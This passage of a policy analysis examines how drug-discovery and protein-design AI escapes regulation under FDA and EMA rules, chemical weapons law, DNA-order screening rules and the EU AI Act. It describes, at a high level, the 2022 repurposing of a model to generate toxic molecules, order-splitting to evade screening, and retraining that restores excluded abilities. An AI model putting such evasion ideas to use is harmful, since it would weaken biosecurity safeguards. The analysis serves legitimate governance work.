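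The FDA can deal with this problem without regulating discovery, because the prediction would be part of an application and therefore subject to the seven steps. Reviewers would need to ask whether the company had used the same model to pick the compound. The exclusion therefore seems reasonable as far as patients are concerned.

The argument does not cover people who are neither patients nor trial participants. Nitazenes, a class of very strong opioids, are an example from long before AI. The Swiss company Ciba discovered them in the 1950s while looking for painkillers, but they never became approved medicines. Their chemistry remained in the published literature, and from about 2019 they appeared in the illegal drug supply and have killed many users. Tests on patients could not have prevented these deaths, because the sellers bypassed the approval process.

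AI could produce many more compounds of this kind, and in 2022 researchers deliberately used a drug discovery model to generate toxic molecules. It is hard to say how much this adds to the danger from a typical company's discarded compounds. The nitazenes came from published research, and a company that keeps its discarded compounds secret presents less risk than one that publishes them. But the FDA's later checks do not reduce that risk.

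### Whether harm to outsiders is the FDA's responsibility

Harm from a compound that nobody submits for approval is probably outside the FDA's mandate. Congress charged the agency with ensuring that drugs are safe and effective, and American law defines a drug largely by its intended use, such as treating a disease or affecting how the body works. An abandoned compound no longer has an intended use. In 2019 the Justice Department advised that the FDA did not have jurisdiction over drugs intended for lawful executions, partly because requiring a drug to be safe makes little sense when it is meant to kill. By the same reasoning, the FDA would have a weak claim to regulate a poison that a company keeps in storage.

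The FDA does consider harm to people other than the intended patients when it reviews a drug. If people might abuse P-41, the company must submit what it knows about the potential for abuse and propose how strictly the law should control the drug. This helps protect people who would take P-41 without a prescription. But the duty is part of the marketing application, so it would not apply to a stronger and more dangerous opioid that the company had dropped from the same list.

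Congress could widen the FDA's mandate, but the FDA may be the wrong agency. Its reviewers weigh a drug's benefits to patients against its risks, and an abandoned compound has no patients to benefit. They have less experience with theft, weapons or illegal markets. Requiring reports of every highly toxic candidate would also create a government database of poisons, which would need protection.

Discovery is therefore a coverage gap, which stricter standards for applications would not close.

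### The European position and the joint principles

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the European Union, includes discovery in its advice on AI but asks little of companies at that stage. Its *Reflection paper on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) states that AI in discovery can have low regulatory impact "if non-optimal performance only affects the developer". If the results become part of the evidence for regulatory review, the company should follow the EMA's principles for nonclinical work. It should also review its models and data for bias, including bias against people with less common genetic variants.

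This is close to the argument from later testing, and it has the same limitation. The EMA considers who is harmed when a model performs badly, but even an accurate list of poisons could harm people far from the developer. The agency grades AI uses by their effect on patient safety and on regulatory decisions, and such a list would rank low on both. The maker of P-41 would be in much the same position in Europe as in the United States, even though the EMA formally includes discovery and the FDA excludes it. The EU's AI Act might have covered this case, but it has its own exemption for research.

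In January 2026 the FDA and the EMA jointly issued ten principles, which appear in the EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026). Under these principles, companies should define a clear context of use, document their data and match their checks to the model's risk. The principles are short and general, and a note from the law firm McGuireWoods, *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development*, describes them as a sign of future guidance rather than formal guidance.

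It is slightly unclear whether the principles extend to discovery. In its announcement, the EMA described them as covering every phase of a medicine "from early research", but the principles concern AI that companies use "to generate or analyse evidence". They list the same four phases as the FDA's draft, although the word "including" before the list leaves room for others. Extending them to discovery would probably make little difference, since a list of candidates isn't evidence about a medicine until someone uses it to support that medicine.

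The principles go a little further than the FDA's draft on security. They call for cybersecurity standards and protection for sensitive data, which could make a list of toxic compounds harder to steal. The draft advises companies to consider cybersecurity but puts the subject out of scope.

### The status of the draft in December 2026

The FDA does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026, nearly two years after the draft. It was still working on one in June, after receiving more than 1,400 comments, according to RAPS's *DIA*, a conference report from a society of regulatory professionals. In mid-2026, the drug centre's web page still called the document a draft and did not include discovery in its list of life-cycle phases.

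There is also little sign that the agency plans to widen the scope. In July the drug centre updated its list of guidance planned for the year. *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported that the new item on AI concerned software in manufacturing and clinical investigations.

Leadership changes at the FDA make the timetable harder to predict. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported that the commissioner, Marty Makary, and the agency's chief AI officer had left. Tala Fakhouri, whom the FDA had named as a contact for the draft, told Bilodeau it was unclear who was now leading the agency-wide work on AI. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said AI remained a top priority. According to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*, he is now leaving too, and Sara Brenner will take over.

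A final version of the guidance could include discovery and still not affect abandoned compounds, because guidance cannot give the FDA powers that Congress has not granted. In October, RAPS reported that a senator had released draft legislation to give the agency new authority over AI. Such a law would close the gap only if it covered compounds that their makers never intend to sell.

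## AI-generated toxic molecules and chemical weapons law

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and obliges its 193 member states to destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees it. Unlike the FDA's rules, the Convention can still apply to a toxic compound that a drug company has abandoned, because whether it bans a poison depends on what someone intends to do with it. But the OPCW's routine inspections rely largely on lists of known chemicals, and an AI model can generate molecules that aren't on any list.

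### The 2022 demonstration

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals is a small American company that uses AI to search for drugs. In 2021, the organisers of a Swiss arms control conference invited the company to speak about how others might misuse this kind of software. The company's researchers say they had never thought about such misuse before. To prepare, they used their own software to look for toxic molecules. Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins of the company described the result in a March 2022 journal article written with the arms control specialists Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi.

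The software generated 40,000 highly toxic molecules within hours, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). They included a known nerve agent and new molecules that appeared to be even more toxic. Tech Brew (2022) reported that it took less than six hours.

"Highly toxic" here means that a model predicted high toxicity. The researchers did not make or test any of the molecules, or work out how to make them, so it is unclear how many of the 40,000 would be poisonous or even stable. The known nerve agent suggests that the model had learned something about toxicity, but one correct prediction is weak evidence about the rest. Even if only 1% of the predictions were correct, 400 of the molecules would be poisonous.

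Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the researchers later briefed the White House science office. Their recommendations included ethics training for scientists, a hotline for reporting suspicious work, and access to published models through a controlled interface. Scientists and companies could adopt most of these without a change in the law.

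In 2023 an advisory board to the US State Department wrote that AI "is likely to lower barriers to biological and chemical weapons development", according to Nextgov's *AI can help predict nuclear threats, but also develop others faster* (2023). A working group of 15 experts studied the subject for the OPCW throughout 2025. In the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the group said it thought it increasingly feasible for people with little training in chemistry to search for toxic molecules with public tools, "without the need for overt or traceable laboratory experimentation".

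The evidence for that last claim is fairly thin. The working group cites the 2022 demonstration, but the people who carried it out had spent decades using computers to design drugs. They showed that the search was quick and easy for experts with their own software, but did not show that a novice could do it.

### Lists and purposes

The Convention has two perimeters. The narrower one consists of three schedules, which list toxic chemicals and the precursors used to make them. Schedule 1 contains chemicals that have few peaceful uses and have been used as weapons or closely resemble those that have. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in large quantities, and Schedule 2 falls in between. Governments must declare facilities that make or handle these chemicals above certain amounts, and OPCW inspectors can then visit. The threshold for Schedule 3 chemicals is 30 tonnes a year.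 Even a laboratory that makes Schedule 1 chemicals is exempt from declaration if it makes less than 100 grams a year for medical or other research.

The wider perimeter is the general purpose criterion, which treats every toxic chemical and precursor as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a purpose the Convention allows and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that this applies whether or not the chemical is on a schedule. Allowed purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. A few grams of a nerve agent in a laboratory that tests antidotes would probably be allowed, but a tonne would not.

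A March 2018 attack in Salisbury, England, showed how the two perimeters can differ. The attackers used a nerve agent that was not on the schedules, but it was still a chemical weapon because of what they intended to do with it. In November 2019 the Convention's members agreed by consensus to add this type of agent to Schedule 1, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

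Some entries in the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules cover whole families of related chemicals, so a molecule nobody has ever made may already be on Schedule 1. Governments must also declare plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year of most unlisted organic chemicals. But the OPCW working group noted that thousands of possible chemicals related to known weapons may be as lethal and fall outside current controls.

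Adding more chemicals to the schedules would not help much. A schedule lists chemicals for companies and governments to declare, which is of little use for a chemical that nobody makes. A public list of newly discovered poisons could also help a poisoner choose which one to make.

### What a file shows about purpose

Suppose the drug company with 10,000 candidate painkillers ranks them by predicted toxicity, and three people get copies of the file. A chemist at the company uses it to avoid dangerous compounds, a government scientist uses it to design better detectors, and the third person wants to poison people. The Convention allows the first two purposes and prohibits the third, but the copies are identical, so an inspector could not tell from them which one belonged to the poisoner.

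The quantity of a chemical someone holds is evidence of its purpose. The number of toxic molecules listed in a file is not, because a company that wants to avoid them may need as long a list as someone who wants to make them. Investigators would have to look at other evidence, such as messages or purchases.

The OPCW working group expects signs of misuse to appear increasingly in how people use online chemistry tools. It suggests looking for unusual patterns of queries, anonymous access to sensitive functions, and rapid work on new precursors with no clear commercial or research reason. These signs could be useful, but a toxicologist's routine work might produce some of them. Many tools are also open source, so users can run them on their own computers without any company seeing the queries.

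Whether the criterion covers a file is also debatable, because it classifies chemicals and a drawing of a molecule is not a chemical. But the Convention bans developing a chemical weapon as well as possessing one, and it doesn't define "develop". Someone who designs a molecule in order to kill people has arguably started to develop a weapon, while someone who generates the same molecule out of curiosity, or for a conference talk about misuse, has not.

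### Rules that could reach the act of generation

The Convention binds governments, which must pass criminal laws that bind people and companies. India's *Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000*, as reproduced by Indian Kanoon, repeats the purpose-based definition and also applies to Indian citizens abroad. American law makes it a crime to knowingly develop, produce, acquire or use a chemical weapon, or to attempt or conspire to do so. It too exempts peaceful purposes, including research, according to the definitions on OpenJurist.

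Chemical weapons laws can apply before a poison exists, because prosecutors can charge people with conspiracy even if no weapon has been made. But they must prove a prohibited purpose, and the police must first have some reason to investigate. No one has to get permission before using AI to generate toxic molecules, or report it afterward.

Export controls apply when someone sends goods, software or technical information to another country, including by email. Governments list the items that need a licence. For chemical weapons, the lists focus on particular precursors, equipment and related know-how, so they generally do not include ordinary drug discovery software. The United States and the European Union also have "catch-all" rules for unlisted items. An American exporter needs a licence if it knows the item will help someone make chemical weapons, and a European exporter needs one if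 its government has told it of such a use. Neither rule applies to a person who generates molecules at home and keeps the file.

Supplier checks begin when someone orders a chemical. The Convention restricts international trade in scheduled chemicals, and many countries control some other precursors. Checks are weaker at companies that make molecules to order. Urbina and his co-authors, quoted by King's College London, described this business as "poorly regulated, with few if any checks" on new and extremely toxic substances.

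Such companies could usefully screen orders from customers who can't make a molecule themselves. A company has to know a molecule's structure to make it, so it could compare the structure with the schedules and run its own toxicity prediction. Some DNA suppliers already screen orders in a similar way. The check would miss a skilled chemist who buys ordinary ingredients and makes the molecule alone.

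Only the suppliers of AI tools could check a request before the model answers it. The OPCW working group suggests that suppliers could verify who their users are, block attempts to design prohibited chemicals, and test models for dangerous abilities before release. The Convention does not require any of these measures. The group found that some suppliers offer their tools with little or no verification.

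| Rule | What must happen before it applies | Could it reach a new molecule in a file? |
|---|---|---|
| Schedules | A facility makes or handles a listed chemical above a threshold | No |
| National criminal law | Someone acts with a prohibited purpose | Yes, if a prosecutor can prove the purpose |
| Export controls | Someone sends an item abroad that is on a list or that catch-all rules cover | Only when the file or software leaves the country |
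| Supplier checks | Someone orders a chemical | No, because the order comes later |
| Checks by AI suppliers | The supplier chooses to check, and the user goes through the supplier | Yes |

### From a design to a weapon

Some chemists and security specialists think the 2022 demonstration caused too much alarm. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the idea of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre", "as if we didn't already have enough of them". Someone who wants to poison people can choose among agents that armies developed decades ago, but it is difficult to synthesize one, produce enough of it and spread it.

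The history of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, supports this view, because the cult had problems with production and delivery that a better molecule would not have solved. Aum had trained chemists, plenty of money and a known nerve agent to copy, but the plant it built to make the agent by the tonne never worked properly. For its attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995, members carried an impure batch in plastic bags and pierced them with umbrellas. The attack killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands, far less harm than the cult had planned.

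Suppose a group needs one year to design a new agent and three more to learn how to make it, produce enough and find a way to release it. An AI model that cuts the design time to a day shortens the project from four years to about three. If the group uses a known agent instead, the model saves it no design time.

The counterargument is that AI has made the design step easy, and that a new molecule might escape both government monitoring and detectors. Governments watch for the ingredients of known agents, and detectors are made to recognise the agents themselves. The OPCW working group worries about such "blind spots" in the schedules, including new routes to known agents that use only unlisted ingredients. A new molecule would probably be most useful to a government or a well-funded group that already has the chemists and the equipment. Urbina and his co-authors had a similar worry about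 "an adversarial state or other actor looking for a technological edge".

AI may also be making the later steps easier. The OPCW working group writes that illicit production used to require extensive practical experience, as well as precursors, specialised equipment and supply chains. AI tools can now suggest how to make a molecule, which replaces some of that experience but none of the materials. Cloud laboratories, where robots carry out experiments that customers order over the internet, could in principle replace some of the equipment. The working group cites a 2025 count by RAND, an American research institute, which found 15 organisations running such laboratories.

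A customer of a cloud laboratory never has to handle the ingredients, so a government that monitors purchases of chemicals and equipment might not notice the customer. But the laboratory receives the instructions and can keep a record of every job. If it checks its customers and their requests, it may be easier to watch than a private workshop. Cloud laboratories are mainly designed for experiments, so they help less with large-scale production and not at all with delivery.

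The objection seems right about the near-term danger from individuals and small groups, but it seems weaker as a reason to leave the rules unchanged. The physical steps are still the best places for checks. However, many existing checks there screen for listed chemicals, and AI makes it easier to design toxic molecules that aren't on the lists.

### What the OPCW has done about AI

The OPCW's scientific advisers noted the growth of shared chemical databases in 2012 and devoted a section of their 2018 report to AI and related subjects. In April 2024, the OPCW held a meeting of experts. According to AiXist (2025), a non-governmental group concerned with AI risks, the participants included people from IBM and Google DeepMind. In October, the OPCW and Morocco held a conference with 190 participants. The working group started in January 2025.

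The group's final report in March 2026 made 16 recommendations. Many concern the OPCW's own use of AI, for example to process governments' declarations and train inspectors. To address misuse, the group recommended that the OPCW keep a list of companies that offer AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, raise their awareness of the Convention, and develop a list of warning signs for national authorities. It also wanted the OPCW to consider using AI to map the chemicals that resemble known weapons. This could help inspectors and laboratories recognise a new agent, but the map would be dangerous if it leaked.

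None of the recommendations would require anyone to report or stop generating toxic molecules. The OPCW working group acknowledged that the organisation has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, but thought it could contribute to certification standards meant to prevent such misuse.

Governments differed over how quickly to act when the OPCW's Executive Council discussed the report in March 2026. Germany's representative welcomed the recommendations and a new post for an AI adviser, and looked forward to "concrete steps" (Korczynski (2026), in *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski*). India only took note of the recommendations. It wanted members to consult first, and to consider the cost and the effect on the OPCW's priorities (India's delegation to the OPCW (2026), in *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of India to the OPCW*). In September China hosted a four-day international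 workshop on AI and chemical safety in Hangzhou. A Chinese vice minister said at the workshop that China was ready to help develop shared AI tools for the prohibition of chemical weapons (People's Daily (2026), in *China to promote int'l cooperation in creating AI public goods*).

A binding duty to declare AI models or their output would probably require an amendment to the Convention, and a single member can block an amendment by voting against it. Members can add chemicals to the schedules by an easier procedure, but they would first have to know which chemicals to add.

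## AI-designed proteins and the screening of DNA orders

A skilled chemist can make some toxic molecules from ordinary ingredients, so there may be no supplier who could notice. Proteins are different because living cells make them by following instructions in DNA. A protein designed on a computer is only a string of letters until someone makes the DNA that encodes it. Laboratories often buy that DNA from specialist companies, so governments can require checks on the orders without regulating the design. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that will require such checks, but only for buyers who receive federal money for life-science research.

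AI tools for biology have improved quickly. Some predict the shape of a protein, others propose proteins that don't exist in nature, and a few can design whole genomes. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a family of models called Evo helped researchers design working viruses that infect bacteria. Such tools are useful for developing medicines, but they could also help design a toxin or a dangerous pathogen.

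### Why the order is a chokepoint

DNA is a chain of units called nucleotides. A cell reads them three at a time, and each group of three specifies one amino acid, the building block of proteins. A protein of 300 amino acids therefore needs about 900 nucleotides of DNA. A researcher sends the protein's DNA sequence to a supplier, who makes and ships the DNA. The researcher then puts the DNA into cells, which produce the protein.

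Concern about DNA synthesis is older than the current AI tools. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002, and that by the mid-2000s private groups were developing screening software for suppliers to use voluntarily. In 2006 a federal advisory board recommended that the government focus on the point where customers order DNA from suppliers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that researchers still see synthesis as the key chokepoint, although AI now affects nearly every step in developing a biological weapon.

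The DNA order is a practical place for a check because the supplier must know the sequence to make the DNA and the address to deliver it. The supplier doesn't need to know whether an AI tool was involved, and researchers remain free to design what they like on a computer.

It is less certain that most routes to harm pass through a DNA order. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University objects that people can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in Science. Her objection is strongest for pathogens that already exist and weaker for an AI-designed protein that resembles nothing in nature, because no organism contains the DNA for it.

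### How a supplier checks an order

A careful supplier checks both the sequence and the customer. Screening software compares the sequence with "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If it finds no match, the supplier can usually fill the order after confirming the customer's identity. If it finds a match, the supplier's staff look more closely at the sequence and ask where the customer works and what the DNA is for. They can then fill the order, refuse it or report it to the authorities.

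A match between a DNA order and a dangerous sequence is weak evidence of bad intent. A vaccine laboratory may need a gene from a dangerous virus, and its order could be identical to a terrorist's. An inspector who found a file listing toxic molecules would have the same difficulty under chemical weapons law. But a DNA supplier can question its customer and learn things the sequence doesn't show, such as whether a university employs the customer and knows about the project.

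Zakaria and colleagues note that developers have had to update screening tools for AI-designed sequences. The think tank CSIS expects that list-based checks "will likely fail to detect AI-generated agents over time". In *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, it recommends a standard system that uses AI to look beyond the lists.

### The American policy of November 2026

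The US health department's first guidance for DNA suppliers, published in 2010, was voluntary. In 2024 the Biden administration required recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed its screening framework, according to a health department web page, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The government relied largely on suppliers' own statements that they complied. A supplier could qualify by posting one on its website, according to a compliance guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025).

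In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The replacement, NSTM-6, arrived 15 months after that deadline. It keeps the link to federal funding but relies much less on suppliers' own statements. This description of NSTM-6 comes mainly from *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

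Suppose a university laboratory with a federal grant wants a gene of 900 nucleotides once the policy is fully in force. The purchase would go roughly as follows:

1. The laboratory chooses a certified company, which the policy calls an "Adherent Supplier". The health department keeps a public list of these companies in coordination with the Department of Agriculture, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from a research training provider.
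2. The supplier verifies who the customer is.
3. The supplier submits the sequence to a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. This applies to every order of 50 or more nucleotides.
4. If the screener flags the order, it reports the order directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. The supplier reports any concerns that it can't resolve.
5. The supplier keeps its records for at least eight years.

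NIST also maintains the list of sequences of concern and tests screeners and suppliers by trying to get past their checks. According to 王, Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted whether NIST would have enough money for so much work in so little time. The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". A separate bill on NIST's screening standards, which went to the Senate in July 2026, would provide $5 million a year, according to BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2025).

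Benchtop synthesizers need different treatment because they make DNA in the buyer's laboratory, where no supplier sees the sequence. The 2024 framework covered the sale of these machines, but a check at the sale can't show what the buyer later makes. Under the new policy, a machine that a federally funded laboratory buys must also block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has verified.

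A university that violates the policy could lose its funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also ties compliance to payment decisions under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government.

The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, ending in October 2027. The 50-nucleotide minimum will therefore take effect later than the Biden administration intended. The 2024 framework would have first set the minimum at 200 nucleotides and lowered it to 50 in October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

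### A rule triggered by the buyer's funding

The policy applies when the buyer has federal funding, regardless of whether AI designed the sequence, how capable the AI was or how large the supplier is. Its trigger is therefore entity-based, while its constraint, on buying synthetic DNA, is activity-based. A loan-to-value limit that applies only to banks has the same structure.

Suppose a university researcher with a federal grant, a scientist at a privately funded company, and a hobbyist all order the same gene. Only the university researcher has to use a certified supplier. The other two can buy from any supplier that will sell to them, and a supplier with no federally funded customers doesn't need certification.

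Funding was probably the most convenient trigger, because the executive branch can attach conditions to its grants fairly easily, while a binding rule for private buyers would probably need new legislation. Trump's 2025 order aimed to extend screening to research without federal funding. The new policy says only that agencies should implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", which NTI describes as an aspiration with no enforcement.

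### What stays outside

Privately funded buyers are the largest gap. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The share of DNA orders outside the policy could be quite different, because pharmaceutical companies are among the main buyers of synthetic DNA and much of what they order is unrelated to pathogens.

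Some private orders will go through the new checks anyway. A supplier with both kinds of customer may find it simpler to screen everyone, and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes the policy will have this effect. But suppliers who serve only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and they may gain business by skipping it, since they can charge less and deliver faster. According to the policy's preamble, responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip safeguards.

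This is mostly a coverage gap, because private buyers were outside the 2024 framework too. Some buyers could also migrate to uncertified suppliers if certified ones raise their prices. Leakage is a less useful measure here than it is for bank lending, because a person planning an attack has the strongest reason to use a supplier that doesn't screen. If a third of DNA orders go to such suppliers, the loss of protection could be much greater than a third.

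Gronvall pointed out that the policy also excludes synthesizers that laboratories already own, and that it encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs but does not require them to. How much this matters will depend partly on how long the old machines last and whether their owners can still get supplies for them.

Esvelt welcomed the policy but thought some of its key language was vague. He was also concerned about the 50-nucleotide minimum, because someone might try to avoid the checks by splitting an order among several suppliers. A lower minimum would give suppliers more false alarms to investigate, since shorter sequences are more likely to match something dangerous by chance.

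Screening also takes up researchers' time. Esvelt expects the policy to greatly increase the work of university biosafety officers. In *Why implementation gaps could undermine synthetic nucleic acid oversight*, Gillum and Moritz warn that recent American rules of this kind could overburden poorly resourced institutions and appear thorough while adding little protection. Gronvall considers screening necessary but wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

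### Two bills in Congress

Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026, S. 3741) in January 2026. The bill would replace the funding trigger with one based on activity. It would cover anyone who makes and sells synthetic DNA to people in the United States, and anyone who makes or resells synthesizers for that market. The regulatory perimeter would then include the hobbyist's order as well as the university's.

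The Commerce Department would have one year after enactment to write rules requiring these suppliers to screen orders and customers. It would also set up audits that include attempts, at random intervals, to get past a supplier's checks. Courts could impose penalties of up to $500,000 on an individual and $750,000 on a company. To address the problem Esvelt raised, the bill calls for a mechanism to detect orders split among suppliers while keeping customers' information private.

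S. 3741 also includes provisions meant to limit the burden on research. Suppliers could offer a faster review to universities and other institutions with a good record, and could skip customer checks for clearly harmless products. Owners wouldn't have to replace or modify machines they already have, although the bill would cover a dealer who resold one. It wouldn't cover a supplier that sold only to customers abroad.

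H.R. 10197, a bipartisan House bill, dates from 31 August 2026 and is before the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026). Its official title refers to the security of DNA synthesis in "interstate and foreign commerce". NTI sees strengths in both bills and wants Congress to combine them into one that covers every supplier, reseller and machine maker, including their sales to foreign customers. It also wants NIST to test screeners against AI-designed sequences. Both bills will expire if they don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. NTI hopes for a law early in the next Congress.

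Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks, all of which S. 3741 would regulate, have endorsed the bill, according to a press release from Senator Cotton's office. Suppliers that already screen would benefit if their competitors had to pay for screening too. That doesn't make the companies wrong, but Mehta and Hopkins warn that large suppliers can comply more easily and that badly written rules could protect them from smaller rivals. Outside the industry, scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in June in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

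### Plans in Britain and the European Union

Britain published screening guidance for suppliers and users of synthetic DNA in October 2024. The guidance covers sequences, customers and benchtop machines, but compliance is voluntary. It is weaker in this respect than the American policy, under which some buyers could lose funding.

The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a European Biotech Act. They would apply to all businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU, regardless of how the buyer is funded. Member states would audit suppliers according to risk, and benchtop machines would need built-in screening. Fines could reach 5 per cent of a company's annual global revenue. For a company with $300 million in revenue, the maximum would be $15 million, 20 times the maximum in S. 3741. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the act in 2027.

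| Rule | Trigger | Are privately funded buyers' orders covered? | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US policy, NSTM-6 | The buyer's federal life-science funding | No | Loss of federal funding |
| S. 3741 (bill) | Selling DNA or synthesizers to people in the US | Yes | Up to $750,000 for a company |
| EU Biotech Act (proposal) | Making or selling DNA in the EU | Yes | Up to 5% of global revenue |
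| UK guidance | None, because it is voluntary | Only if the supplier chooses | None |

Foreign suppliers of synthetic DNA would have to follow American rules to sell to American buyers, who account for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the world's purchases. Mehta and Hopkins think that rules for the American market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. That estimate seems too high for NSTM-6, which covers only part of the market.

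Worldwide coverage appears to be low. Only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that can be identified from public information, according to figures that Zakaria and colleagues cite. Other suppliers may screen without saying so, and the count gives a tiny supplier as much weight as a very large one. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, sets a far higher target of more than 80 per cent of suppliers screening both orders and customers by 2030.

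Monrad and colleagues also want enough secrecy that a criminal can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. The American list of certified suppliers may work against this goal, because it also shows who isn't certified. But federally funded laboratories need to know where they may buy, so it is hard to see how the government could keep the list secret. The problem would largely disappear if the rules covered every supplier.

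### Safeguards in the design tools

Some safeguards apply before anyone places an order. Christine Wormuth, who heads NTI, argues that screening should be one layer among several, including managed access. Such safeguards could help where suppliers don't screen orders. But many small companies and university groups make biological design tools, and state laws with revenue or computing thresholds do not cover most of them.

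**Watermarking.** Google DeepMind has developed SynthID Bio, which adds a hidden pattern to a protein by adjusting some of its amino acids. A DNA supplier with the right key can detect the pattern and compare it with what the customer said about the design. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* (2026) describes it as a proof of concept that doesn't impair the protein's function. If that holds for many kinds of protein, watermarking should hinder research little, although tool developers and suppliers would have to agree on how to use it.

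A watermark shows that a protein came from a particular tool, which is reassuring if that tool has good safeguards, but it can't stop anyone from misusing the tool. If a supplier receives 100 unfamiliar sequences and finds a trusted watermark in 60, its staff can spend most of their time on the other 40. But a missing watermark is only weak grounds for suspicion, because most tools don't add one, and a watermark would give false reassurance if the tool's safeguards had failed. The method also works only if the supplier checks for the watermark, so it makes screening more efficient but doesn't replace it.

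Under managed access, a developer keeps a model on its own computers, checks who its users are and can refuse some requests. It can then withdraw access from someone who misuses the model, which is impossible once that person has downloaded it. There is little direct evidence of how much this reduces misuse.

In May 2024, DeepMind released AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting the structure of proteins and other molecules, through a website with limits on use, partly for commercial reasons. Many scientists complained that they couldn't check the work or build on it. DeepMind released the code that November and gave academics access to the trained model on request. By then, other groups had published similar models that anyone could download. Managed access can therefore slow legitimate research and still give only temporary protection, unless other developers adopt it too. The case for it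 is stronger when a model can do something dangerous that no open model can.

**Limits on training data.** Developers can also leave data about dangerous organisms out of a model's training. The developers of Evo 2, a 2025 model in the Evo family, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and found that the model performed poorly on those viruses. This offers some protection even when the model is public, but other researchers have found that further training can restore some of the missing ability.

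Leaving organisms out of the training data mainly hinders people who study them, including those who develop vaccines and antiviral drugs. It should affect work on bacteria, crops or industrial enzymes much less. A developer could reduce the problem by giving approved virologists a second model trained on the full data, which would combine data limits with managed access.

NSTM-6 regulates purchases of DNA and synthesizers, so it leaves these choices to the developers. Another White House policy, issued in July 2026 on high-risk biological research, calls for monitoring the dangers of AI, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). CSIS goes further, recommending that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test the most advanced biological design tools, including non-commercial ones, for dangerous abilities.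 These tests could help show which tools need restrictions and which can safely remain open.

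## The EU AI Act and its exemptions for research

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) regulates AI itself, whereas the rules on medicines, chemical weapons and DNA orders apply to AI only through what someone does with its output. Yet the Act imposes almost no duties on a model that designs proteins or toxic molecules, partly because of its exemptions for research and partly because specialised scientific models fall outside both groups of AI that it regulates most heavily.

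### Two perimeters

The Act draws one of its perimeters by use, and Article 6 classifies an AI system as "high-risk" based on its intended purpose. Annex III lists sensitive uses, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) names employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among them. Annex I covers AI in products such as medical devices, for which other EU law already requires a safety check. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants will have to manage its risks, document how it works and allow for human oversight. A company that sells software for ranking restaurants will have none of these duties, even if the software works in the same way.

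The other perimeter, added late, covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by intended purpose, but ChatGPT, released the following year, had no single purpose. *Lineage Entries* (Lenhart, Adams and colleagues) describes the negotiations that followed. The European Parliament wanted public disclosures for all such models. National governments preferred self-regulation because they feared rules would hold back young European companies. The Commission proposed heavier duties for the most capable models, and the final Act has tiers of this kind.

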